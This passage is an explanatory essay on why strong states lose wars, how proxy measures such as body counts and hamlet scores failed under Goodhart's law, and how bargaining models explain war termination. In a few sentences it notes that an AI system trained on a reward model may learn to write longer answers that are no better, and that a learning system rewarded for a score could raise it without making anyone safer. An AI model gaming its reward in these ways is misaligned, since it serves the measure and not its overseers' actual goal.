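Mack's explanation is that the two sides have different stakes. Algerian rebels could not invade France, so the war was limited for the French and total for the Algerians. In a total war, a government gives the fighting priority over everything else. In a limited war, the fighting competes with schools, taxes and politicians' careers, and opposition grows as casualties and spending mount with no visible gain. The guerrillas therefore need to avoid being crushed and to keep inflicting these losses. In 1957 French paratroopers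 destroyed the rebel network in the city of Algiers, partly through widespread torture, which helped turn opinion in France against the war. The rebels never regained the military initiative, yet France gave up Algeria in 1962.

Mack draws mainly on wars that strong states lost, so he can show how such losses happen but not how common they are. Arreguín-Toft tried to count them. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's figure because big powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the ratio was still at least 5 to 1. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 53 to 1.

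He argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides' strategies match. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare or by making civilians suffer. If both sides use the same approach, nothing shields the weaker one and it should lose quickly. If the approaches differ, the war drags on and the stronger side's public loses patience. In his data, strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach. Weak sides won 63% of the wars in which the approaches differed, and those wars lasted nearly twice as long on average.

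Weak sides have also done better over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a reading note on the book that grew out of the article, puts the strong side's share of victories at 88% for 1800–1849, 80% for 1850–1899, 65% for 1900–1949, and 49% for 1950–1999.

Arreguín-Toft's figures suggest that mismatched strategies account for only a small part of this trend, though he attributes it to their growing number. Mismatches rose from 6% of wars in the first period to 22% in the last. If a mismatch raises the weak side's chance of prevailing from 24% to 63%, the increase in mismatches should have added about six percentage points to its success rate, which actually rose by about 39. This estimate is rough, because the book's cases differ slightly from the article's and some wars lack strategy data, but most of the change must have some other cause.

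Lyall and Wilson propose that states began losing to insurgents more often because their armies mechanized. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from local people, usually by force, and in doing so learned to tell insurgents from bystanders. After the First World War, armies moved in vehicles and brought their supplies with them. They met fewer local people and lost this ability, so they punished bystanders and created new enemies. The win rate of states that were not great powers fell just as sharply, from 80% to 33%, so the pattern is not limited to distant empires.

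### Aims that force can seize and aims that need consent

Unlike these explanations, Sullivan's puts much weight on what the strong side was trying to achieve. It holds that a powerful state goes to war only if it expects to achieve its aim without sacrificing more than it is willing to. How much it actually has to sacrifice depends partly on how well each side can destroy the other's forces, which a government can estimate in advance from troops and weapons. It also depends on how much suffering the target will accept before it gives in, which is much harder to know.

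How much each of these matters depends on the aim. To drive an army out of a province or overthrow a government, an attacker has to beat the forces in its way, but it doesn't need the loser's consent. Sullivan calls these "brute force" aims. To make a government stop arming rebels, the attacker needs it to change its behaviour, which it can refuse to do for as long as it is willing to bear the pain. Most aims fall between the two. The closer an aim is to the second kind, the more its cost depends on the target's will, and the worse the attacker's estimate of that cost is likely to be.

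An invented example shows the effect. Let *F* be the cost of defeating the target's forces, *T* the cost of outlasting its will, and *d* the degree to which the aim depends on compliance, from 0 to 1. The total cost is then

(1 − *d*) · *F* + *d* · *T*.

Suppose *F* is 10 and *T* is 80, but the attacker believes *T* is only 40. The attacker will accept losses of up to 50. If *d* is 0.1, it expects losses of 13 and actually suffers 17, which is only slightly more. If *d* is 0.9, it expects losses of 37 and attacks, but winning would actually require losses of 73. It gives up at 50, with its army undefeated and its aim unachieved. The attacker has misjudged the enemy's will by the same amount in both wars.

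The results fit this account. A later article by Sullivan, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, found that major powers' interventions for brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75% of the time. Those that needed the target's compliance lasted 36 months and succeeded less than half the time. Sullivan and Michael Koch found a wider gap in a study of 126 uses of force since 1945. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, their study found that force almost always worked for aims such as overthrowing a government or defending an ally, but fewer than a third of attempts to impose political change succeeded.

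Sullivan's 2007 model estimated a 93% chance of success for the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War and a 7% chance for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and it correctly classified 80% of the conflicts. That is a good fit, but fitting wars whose results are already known is easier than forecasting new ones. Always predicting the more common outcome would also be correct more than half the time.

### How far to trust the numbers

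Each percentage depends on someone's decision about who won. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel defeated Egypt's army at Suez but had to withdraw under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. Arreguín-Toft's appendix lists that war as a win for the strong side. Lyall and Wilson count the second Boer War as a British win. Yet the 1902 peace treaty promised the Boers eventual self-government, and by 1910 a former Boer general was prime minister of a united South Africa. Strategies are no easier to classify. Arreguín-Toft's article describes Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but the appendix codes it as one of matching approaches.

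Arreguín-Toft, in his totals, and Lyall and Wilson, in their long-run trend line, count a draw as a failure for the stronger side. This is reasonable for testing whether strength gets a state what it wanted, but a draw does not mean that the weaker side got what it wanted. Zhukov examined almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that the importance of a state's type of government, relative to other causes of success, depends on how strictly one defines success.

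In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli used a military standard of success instead of a political one. They counted foreign powers as successful in 40 of 66 wars against insurgents, with a success rate of 72% before 1946 and 48% afterwards. That is a fall of 24 points, compared with the 41 points Lyall and Wilson found for great powers. The samples and dividing dates differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that armies' ability to win the fighting has declined less than governments' ability to get what they wanted from it.

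Researchers also dispute the cause of the decline. M. Shane Smith and Nathan Toronto argued in 2010 that mechanisation does not explain it. Lyall and Wilson concede that their list of early insurgencies is surely incomplete, partly because some states destroyed rebel groups so thoroughly that little record survives. They point out that adding such cases would make the decline steeper, which is true if the missing wars were mostly government victories. The wars may also have changed. Many nineteenth-century campaigns were conquests, in which an empire wanted land and could take it. Later campaigns were more often meant to keep a friendly government in power, which required the population to tolerate it. On Sullivan's account, that change alone would lower the success rate.

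A selection effect also distorts the record, because the wars we observe are not a fair sample of all the disputes that could have led to war. Strong states choose many of their wars and avoid those they expect to lose, which should make their record look better than their strength warrants. But weak states often give in to a threat without fighting. Lists of wars leave out these successes for strong states, and the opponents who do fight are unusually stubborn, which makes the record look worse. Nobody knows how far the two distortions cancel out.

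Choosing when to fight has not guaranteed success. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started large interstate wars won 55% of the 79 fought between 1815 and 1991, but only 33% of the 23 fought after 1945. They conclude that governments are misjudging their chances more often. Their data cover regular wars between states, so guerrilla resistance cannot fully explain the disappointing results.

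### Wars that fighting did settle

Battles can decide wars. In 1945 the Allies destroyed the German armed forces, occupied the country and ended the Nazi state. Japan surrendered after its navy could no longer fight and American bombers had burned most of its large cities, two of them with atomic bombs. Neither country has fought its former enemies since. Mack, who studies failure in war, treats the world wars as a different type of conflict, in which both sides' survival was at stake and governments could mobilise nearly everything they had.

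Force could achieve the Allies' first aims, which were to disarm Germany and Japan and remove their governments. Building peaceful democracies afterwards required the cooperation of millions of Germans and Japanese, and the occupiers got it in Japan and the western part of Germany. Total defeat had discredited the old leaders, and resistance had little prospect of success. Emperor Hirohito told his subjects to accept the surrender, so the Americans could rule Japan through a government that people still obeyed. Germans in the western zones had a strong reason to prefer their occupiers to the Soviet Union. Overwhelming force helped to produce compliance, but so did conditions that an army can't count on finding elsewhere. The Allies had also beaten Germany in 1918, but they had to fight it again 21 years later.

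Smaller wars have been decisive too, including two in which the winning side wanted something it could take or destroy. India's army defeated Pakistan's forces in the east in under two weeks in December 1971, and Bangladesh has been independent ever since. Sri Lanka fought the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, for a quarter of a century before destroying them in 2009, with terrible loss of civilian life. The Tamil demand for self-rule remained unmet, but the war did not resume.

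### What an advantage in fighting is worth

These studies do not quite measure fighting skill. Arreguín-Toft's index of power counts people and soldiers but does not measure how good the soldiers are. By that index, the strong side was China against Japan in 1894, Russia against Japan in 1904, and Israel's neighbours in 1967. He lists all three wars as defeats for the strong side, though in each case the side with fewer people had the better military. Some of the "weak" victories therefore show how much fighting skill can achieve.

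A better general, human or artificial, should help most when a state can achieve its aim by force alone. Such aims also come closest to having a win condition, since anyone can check whether an army has left a province, and a simulator could score it. The advantage shrinks as the aim depends more on the enemy's consent. More efficient destruction may still help by making refusal more harmful to the enemy, but it can also increase opposition, as French torture did in Algeria.

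Winning battles can even prolong a losing war. A historian of the Middle Ages, quoted in an Air University book review, attributes the length of the Hundred Years War to English victories that came often enough to sustain hope but never added up to winning the war. A commander who improved the results of every battle could leave the government in the same position if its judgement of what the enemy would accept did not also improve.

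## Measures of progress in counterinsurgency and how they failed

In 1944 people could follow the Allied advance across France by moving pins on a map. An insurgency has no front line to follow, since guerrillas live among the population and may control a village at night that the government controls by day. Headquarters therefore count enemy dead, safe villages, local soldiers trained and the like. Commanders need such measures to decide what to do next, and *Embracing the Fog of War*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, adds that taxpayers need them to see where a war is heading.

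Each of these counts is a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. In Vietnam the American goal was a stable non-communist state that could survive without massive American help. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe what the armed services counted on the way to it. The army favoured the number of enemy dead, days of large operations, ammunition used, and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The air force counted flights and bomb tonnage. The marines, who put more effort into aid and village security, counted those. Several of these are measures of effort, which can rise whether or not the war is going well. (The 2026 tally of destroyed Iranian targets had a similar weakness.)

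### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The general form of this observation, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

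The simplest is regressional Goodhart, which needs only an imperfect measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as

*M* = *G* + ξ,

where *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Suppose a general promotes the officer whose unit reports the most enemy dead. The top report probably combines a good performance with a generous count. If performance and counting error are independent, vary equally and follow the normal bell curve, a unit that reports 100 more deaths than average has on average killed only 50 more. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount the reports.

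Extremal Goodhart occurs when hard pressure on a measure pushes it outside the range in which it tracked the goal. A larger army is usually a stronger one, provided it has enough officers, trainers and equipment. In Afghanistan the coalition kept raising its targets for the size of the local forces, whether or not it had met the previous ones. The police had 93,809 members in November 2009, and planners had already set goals of 109,000 for October 2010 and 134,000 for the year after. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), cites a 2010 warning by the analyst Anthony Cordesman against expanding the forces faster than they could absorb recruits, which the coalition did not always heed.

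Causal Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal move together for some other reason, so that raising one does nothing for the other. Safe districts tend to have more roads under repair, partly because builders can work there, and paying for roads in a dangerous district may not make it safer. Dell and Querubin cite a randomised experiment in which Afghanistan's largest development programme improved security and attitudes to the government, but only in regions that were already fairly secure. (In AI training, a system rewarded by a model of human approval may likewise learn to write longer answers that are no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.)

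Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people manipulate the measure. The Colombian army rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas, and some soldiers murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. They killed at least 6,402 people this way between 2002 and 2008, according to Colombia's peace tribunal.

### Body counts and the crossover point

American commanders in Vietnam counted the enemy dead because they wanted to reach what they called the crossover point, at which the Vietcong lost more people through death and desertion than they recruited. If the South Vietnamese could keep Vietcong numbers falling as American troops left, the war would be won.

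The plan assumed that killing did not itself produce recruits. Suppose the Vietcong would recruit *R* people a month in any case, and that each loss *L* brings in another *k* recruits through grief or anger. Monthly recruitment is then *R* + *kL*, and the crossover requires

*L* > *R* / (1 − *k*).

Suppose *R* is 5,000. If *k* is zero, 5,000 losses a month are enough to reach the crossover. If *k* is 0.5, it takes 10,000, and if *k* is 1 or more, no number of losses is enough. These figures are invented, but deaths did lead people to enlist. Dell and Querubin quote a soldier who decided to go south and fight immediately after losing a fiancé in an American air strike on Haiphong.

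The body count was also unreliable, because it mixed civilians with insurgents and units exaggerated it. Many officers treated a high count as a mark of success, which gave troops a reason to shoot when they were unsure who was in front of them. In 1970 the army's general counsel examined whether pressure for a high body count had led soldiers to break the rules on when they could open fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. In a survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19% said that soldiers throughout the chain of command had followed those rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969.

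These mechanisms overlapped in the body count. Inflated reports were adversarial, but even honest reporting could have failed, because a higher count did not necessarily bring the war closer to the crossover point, where enemy losses would exceed replacements.

### How a questionnaire became a security score

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam began in 1967, tried to measure how secure each hamlet was. At first, American district advisers graded hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their staff worked with South Vietnamese officials to answer 169 monthly and quarterly questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy.

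A mainframe computer then turned the answers into a grade. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, and for each group it began by treating the five grades as equally likely. It revised those probabilities with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(grade | answers) ∝ P(answer 1 | grade) × P(answer 2 | grade) × …

An answer that was common in E hamlets and rare in A hamlets, such as a report of guerrilla attacks, shifted probability towards E. An A was worth 5 points and an E was worth 1. If the computer gave a hamlet a 50% chance of being an A, 40% of being a B and 10% of being a C, the average was 4.4 points, which the computer rounded to 4, a B. It combined each hamlet's 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until a single grade remained, and military planners saw only that grade.

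The arithmetic was precise, but some of its inputs were guesses. For one group of questions, the designers wrote to officers in the field to ask for estimates of the probabilities, telling them they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the outliers and averaged the rest.

David Donovan, a Vietnam veteran and memoirist, recalled that overworked advisers rushed the forms or delegated them, and gave better answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was widespread, since scores tended to fall during the years they studied. They find that large changes in the score coincided with real changes in security.

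In *No Sure Victory* (2011), a study of how the army measured progress in Vietnam, the historian Gregory Daddis argues that the army's main fault was relying too much on summary statistics without carefully working out what they implied about its policies, rather than any lack of effort in collecting data. In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Connable (2012) criticises centralised, quantitative assessment more broadly, in both Vietnam and Afghanistan. A national average can hide how the same event means different things in different places. A month without attacks may mean that the guerrillas have gone, or that they control the valley and have nobody left to fight. Connable proposes "contextual assessment", which combines the numbers with local commanders' accounts of what they mean. This should preserve more information, but it relies on the judgement of commanders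 who are assessing their own work, and the results would be harder to add up into a score.

### What rounding revealed about bombing

Planners used the hamlet grade, among other things, to choose where to send air strikes. Comparing bombed hamlets with the rest does not isolate the effect of those strikes, because planners tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already growing. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin avoided this problem by using the rounding of scores in the grading system. Two hamlets with almost identical answers could get different grades if one scored 4.49 on a group of questions and the other 4.51. Near such a threshold, which hamlet got the lower grade was close to random.

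The computer never printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and from probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They studied about 12,200 hamlets with scores near a threshold. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above. The average share was 28%.

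Hamlets on the two sides had been similar beforehand. There was no such gap in 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but planners did not yet receive them. Nor did the researchers find that the grade steered ground troops, naval attacks or aid teams. They could therefore attribute later differences between the hamlets to bombing, and estimate its effect as

(outcome just below − outcome just above) / (bombing just below − bombing just above).

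The table gives the estimated effect of moving from no bombing to the average level, which was strikes in 26% of months, over the period until the Americans withdrew.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of bombing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a Vietcong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Vietcong political branch is active | 25% | +25 |
| Vietcong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
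| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts are filled | 84% | −21 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households take part in civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

Bombing strengthened the insurgents and weakened the state it was meant to protect. It also drove fewer villagers into the cities than some strategists had hoped. When bombing made a hamlet less secure, the hamlet's next score fell, which made further bombing more likely.

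Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a military boundary. The army commanded the southern side and relied on heavy firepower, while the marines commanded the northern side, placed small units in villages and supported schools and clinics. Hamlets on the marines' side suffered fewer Vietcong attacks and had better education and health care, although the Vietcong's political branch was about as active on both sides. In opinion surveys covering a wider area, people in the marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. This evidence is weaker than the bombing result, because only 302 hamlets were close enough to the boundary to compare and the two services may have differed in other ways.

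The bombing estimates have limits too. They cover only places that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade, not strikes they would have ordered anyway because they had good intelligence about an important target. The conventional 95% confidence interval for the effect on guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Many of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the score, and advisers might have shaded their answers, though military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction. The study does not establish whether the marines' approach was better than staying out of Vietnam. The result also does not hold everywhere, since Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling of villages in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks from them.

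Unlike the body count, the hamlet score tracked security reasonably well. Planners erred in how they responded to low scores, and their own records contained evidence of the error. A learning system rewarded for raising the score could in principle have learned that bombing lowered it, so an imperfect measure can still be useful. But the system would also have been rewarded for raising the score in ways that made no one safer.

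### Afghanistan's trained soldiers and lost districts

The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghan security forces that collapsed in August 2021. The most basic measure of progress was the number of soldiers and police. Some were "ghost soldiers" who existed only on the payroll and whose salaries other people collected. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) estimates that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify. SIGAR (2019) reported that the American command was by then counting only people enrolled with biometric data such as fingerprints. This made the count more accurate, but it still did not measure leadership, morale or corruption, all of which SIGAR links to the collapse.

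The coalition also rated how well Afghan units could fight. Under the system it used until 2010, a unit that improved lost coalition support, which gave units a reason not to improve. The coalition then kept changing the labels on the replacement scale:

| Rank | April 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent with advisors |
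| Second | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
| Third | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Effective with assistance | Effective with assistance |
| Fourth | Barely effective | Developing | Developing with partners |
| Lowest | Ineffective | Established | Established |

By October 2010, no Afghan unit could receive a rating that sounded like failure. The goal was a force that could operate without the coalition, yet by August 2011 the highest rating was for units that still had foreign advisers. SIGAR concludes that these rating systems became a way to create an illusion of progress.

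Civilian agencies had similar problems. According to *U.S. Lessons Learned in Afghanistan* (Sopko, 2020), the American aid agency claimed that Afghan life expectancy had risen by 22 years between 2002 and 2010, but a later World Health Organization report put the gain at six years for men and eight for women. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, also told Congress that the American rule-of-law strategy had 27 performance measures in 2009 and none in 2013.

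Assessments of district control, by contrast, kept producing bad results. The share of Afghan districts under government control or influence fell from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018, KCUR (2019) reported. In November 2017 the American commander, John Nicholson, had called control of the population the "most telling" measure of success, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2019). His target was 80% of the population, but the last reported figure was about 63%, according to Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent*. The coalition then stopped making the assessments. It had already stopped releasing unclassified figures for Afghan casualties in 2017, TOLOnews reported.

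The military told SIGAR that it had dropped the district figures because the assessments were partly subjective and had little value for the new commander's decisions. VOA reported that a spokesman called them redundant and said that the intelligence agencies produced their own. According to SIGAR's *Operation Oversight Ep 13 Transcript*, the command also said that tracking control no longer served its goal, which was now a negotiated settlement. Territory affected what the Taliban could demand in negotiations, so it's hard to see why it stopped mattering, although a change of aims can make an old measure less useful. SIGAR replied that, despite their limitations, the figures were the only unclassified ones from the command that consistently tracked security, The Hill's *US military no longer tracking who controls Afghan districts* reported.

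Some officials had lost faith in measurement. One told SIGAR in 2016 that the government had tried troop numbers, levels of violence and control of territory, and that none of them gave an accurate picture. The district figures had shown the trend correctly, but they could not have shown how quickly the Afghan forces would collapse once American support ended.

### Ukraine's points for verified hits

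Ukraine is fighting a conventional war with a front line, but it now uses counts of enemy losses to distribute weapons. According to President of Ukraine (2026), drones destroy more than 80% of enemy targets. The government launched its Army of Drones Bonus scheme in April 2025, and since August 2025 units have been able to spend their points in an online market run by the government agency Brave1. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, summarised the scheme as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The Washington Post (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

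The government changes the point values as its needs change. By August 2025 a tank was worth only eight points and a Russian drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* reports that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has mentioned about six points for killing a soldier and up to 50 for destroying a mobile rocket launcher, but the Post says the values are now classified. Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded. In 2026 the ministry extended the scheme to snipers and some air-defence crews, and it planned to vary the points with the range of a hit, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*.

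Ukraine's scheme to reward drone units for battlefield results recorded 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 confirmed kills in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026). The new Brave1 Market took orders for 22,000 drones and other items in its first weeks, with an average delivery time of ten days, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* later put the total at more than 500,000 drones for over 400 units in less than a year. The officials who publish these totals also run the scheme, and the Post could not verify the videos from the brigade it visited.

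Fedorov defends the scheme as a fair and direct incentive that quickly sends equipment to the units that use it best. It also shows the ministry which weapons work. Two objections to the body count in Vietnam are relevant to the scheme. The first was that soldiers counted civilians and invented kills. Video evidence makes that harder, although a blurred flash on a screen can still leave doubt about who died. The second was that the count rewarded killing regardless of whether it helped to win the war, and video doesn't solve that problem. A unit that holds a quiet but important stretch of front will earn few points, and may then have fewer drones when the Russians attack it. A crew may prefer an easy target to one that matters more to the troops beside it. Awarding points for reconnaissance and evacuation reduces the disadvantage to units on quiet stretches, but the ministry has to notice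 each such gap before it can assign points to address it.

The price list works much like the victory points in a wargame, except that officials can see how units respond and change the prices as the war goes on. They still set the prices using their own judgement about the war. They cannot learn from the scheme whether Russia will lose soldiers faster than it can replace them, or whether its losses will change its government's mind.

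### When a proxy holds up

Some proxies have worked well. During the Second World War, the Allies compared the merchant shipping that German submarines sank with the shipping that Allied yards built. By 1943 the yards were building far more than the submarines sank, which correctly indicated that Germany was losing the battle for the Atlantic. Ships are easy to count, and Britain depended on them for food, fuel and troops. Even in Vietnam, some officials learned from the measurements. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had brought much of the counting into the war, began urging President Johnson to plan a way out as early as 1966, as unfavourable evidence mounted.

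Part of the difference is statistical. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that if the discrepancy ξ follows a normal distribution, so that huge errors are extremely rare, pushing the measure up does only mild harm. If huge errors are more common than huge real successes (ξ has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than *G*), the highest values come mostly from error, and among them a higher score can even go with a worse result. Slight miscounts of ships are the mild kind of error. A unit that can report any number of bodies may produce huge errors, and a commander who rewards the highest figure will tend to select them.

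A proxy is also safer if the people who report it gain nothing from a high figure, or if someone independent checks it. The hamlet score had some of this protection, because the army kept the computer's probability tables secret from the advisers who filled in the forms. Ukraine cannot hide its scale of rewards from its own units, because an incentive works only if people know what earns a reward. Raising the proxy also has to help bring about the goal, and the people in charge have to stay within the range where they have checked that it does. If the goal changes, somebody has to revise the measure.

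A proxy can meet all of these conditions and still cover only part of a war. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion by the North Vietnamese army, with tanks and artillery. Even accurate scores for every hamlet would not have measured whether South Vietnam's army could stop that invasion.

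## Ending a war as a bargain between changing beliefs

A government usually needs the enemy's agreement to end a war, however well it measures its own progress. Clausewitz's rule about sacrifice and value is about when one side should stop, but a settlement has to suit both. Many wars end in a settlement while both armies can still fight. In principle, the two governments could have agreed to the same terms before the war and avoided the deaths and expense.

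Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops governments from reaching a peaceful deal. Fighting might look attractive because each government expected to gain more than it lost, or because no world authority exists to forbid war, but neither point explains why no peaceful deal looked better to both sides.

### Why a deal usually exists

Suppose a disputed province is worth 1 to each side, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Side A believes it would win with probability *a*, and fighting would cost it *c*(A). War is therefore worth *a* − *c*(A) to A, which will accept any share at least that large. Side B believes that A would win with probability *b*, so B expects to keep 1 − *b* − *c*(B) by fighting and will let A have any share up to *b* + *c*(B). A deal is possible if

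*a* − *c*(A) ≤ *b* + *c*(B).

The shares between these two limits form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If the two sides agree on A's chances, *a* equals *b* and the range always exists, because fighting costs both of them something. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, either of whom can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. The fight is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. War in this model is general-sum, since the costs destroy part of what the two sides are dividing.

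The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with everything they have and that they can divide the prize.

### Beliefs that leave no room for a deal

Now suppose the sides disagree. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. A needs at least 0.6 of the province and B will concede at most 0.5, so they fight. No deal is possible whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.3) is larger than the combined costs (here 0.2).

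After some months of battle, A has lowered its estimate to 0.6 and B has raised its own to 0.5. If each side would still lose 0.1 by fighting on, A will accept as little as 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.6, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 suits both. The model doesn't determine which they choose. At the start, both would have turned down a split that gave A 0.55.

Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a rational disagreement requires private information. Each side knows things about its own troops and plans that the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each gains from looking stronger than it is, so neither can trust what the other says.

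Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff rated Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. If Japan had announced these advantages, the Russians would have dismissed the claim as a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

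Eighteen months of war with Japan changed Russian minds. Min's *Words of War* describes how Tsar Nicholas II kept hoping for victory through a run of defeats. Japan then won at Mukden in March 1905, in a battle with more than 150,000 casualties, and defeated a Russian fleet at Tsushima in May. The first talks began 95% of the way through the war and produced a treaty in less than a month.

### Learning from battles and from offers

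Fearon's basic model treats a war as a single gamble. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that fighting is better understood as part of the bargaining, and several models of that process soon followed. Typically, one side makes an offer, the other accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leads to a battle and then another offer. In the model that Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner published in 2002, an attacker learns about a defender's strength both from battles and from the offers the defender refuses. In Branislav Slantchev's 2003 model, both sides learn in both ways, and they stop fighting once their expectations are close enough. Robert Powell (2004) separated uncertainty about who is stronger from uncertainty about how much loss the enemy will bear.

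Battles are informative because an army can't easily fake them. In the worked example, the two estimates move closer together because each side discovers something the other had been hiding. A learns that B has more reserves than expected, and B learns that A's artillery is better than expected.

Offers reveal willingness to fight. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5 and fighting would cost A 0.1, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. If B's cost is 0.1, B will concede up to 0.6. If B's cost is 0.3, it will concede up to 0.8. A can demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it. Or it can demand 0.8, which a reluctant B will accept and a tough B will refuse, leaving A with a war worth 0.4. If *q* is the probability that B is reluctant, the larger demand pays when

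0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) > 0.6,

which means when *q* is above one half. A then knowingly risks a war it could have avoided. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is tough, because a reluctant B would make the same announcement. If B refuses and fights, however, A learns that B is tough and can lower its demand.

More information can also make war more likely for a time. If A puts *q* at 0.4, it makes the safe demand. If a misleading sign of weakness raises *q* to 0.6, A demands 0.8, which by its own estimate carries a 40% risk of war. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that noisy signals about relative strength can also raise the risk of war in the short and medium run, although the risk falls in the very long run. According to *Slow to Learn*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, beliefs may also fail to converge if one side doesn't know how much of its territory the other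 wants to conquer.

### Promises that nobody enforces

Two governments that agree about everything can still fail to settle if they expect each other to break the deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. No court can reliably enforce a treaty between states the way courts can enforce a contract between companies.

It can arise when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B did, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.6, and B only if it concedes no more than 0.5, so no split satisfies both. These are the same limits as in the earlier example, but here neither side is mistaken.

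A shift in power can have a similar effect. A rising country may promise not to exploit its strength later, but it will have good reason to ask for more once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now. Giving up territory can itself shift power, since a country that cedes a fortified district will be less able to resist the next demand.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes a less convincing explanation for war. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne in 1870, and the dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian War. But most disputes involve several issues, and governments can add money or concessions elsewhere to even out a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When leaders reject such deals, Fearon suspects the reason is usually domestic politics, such as nationalism that makes selling land unacceptable. In principle, two states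 could even draw lots for a throne, but the loser might go to war anyway, so the difficulty is again a commitment problem.

The model also treats each state as a single player, although the leader who decides may not suffer the losses. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that leaders consider what will happen to them if they lose. After a modest defeat, a democratic leader usually risks only losing office, and a dictator with an effective police force may survive. Leaders of regimes between these two types may face exile, prison or death whether the defeat is small or large, so they have little to lose by gambling on victory. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's demands grew during the First World War as its prospects got worse, when under the simple bargaining model they should have shrunk.

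### Evidence from past wars

If battles change beliefs, they should help predict when wars end. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested this with US Army data on 379 land battles in fifteen twentieth-century wars. He divided the wars into 35 pairs of opponents and examined how the last battle each pair fought differed from the others. If governments are learning who is stronger, peace should become steadily more likely as the fighting goes on. If they are finding out who was bluffing, peace should become more likely at first, as the bluffers give up, and then less likely, because only determined opponents remain.

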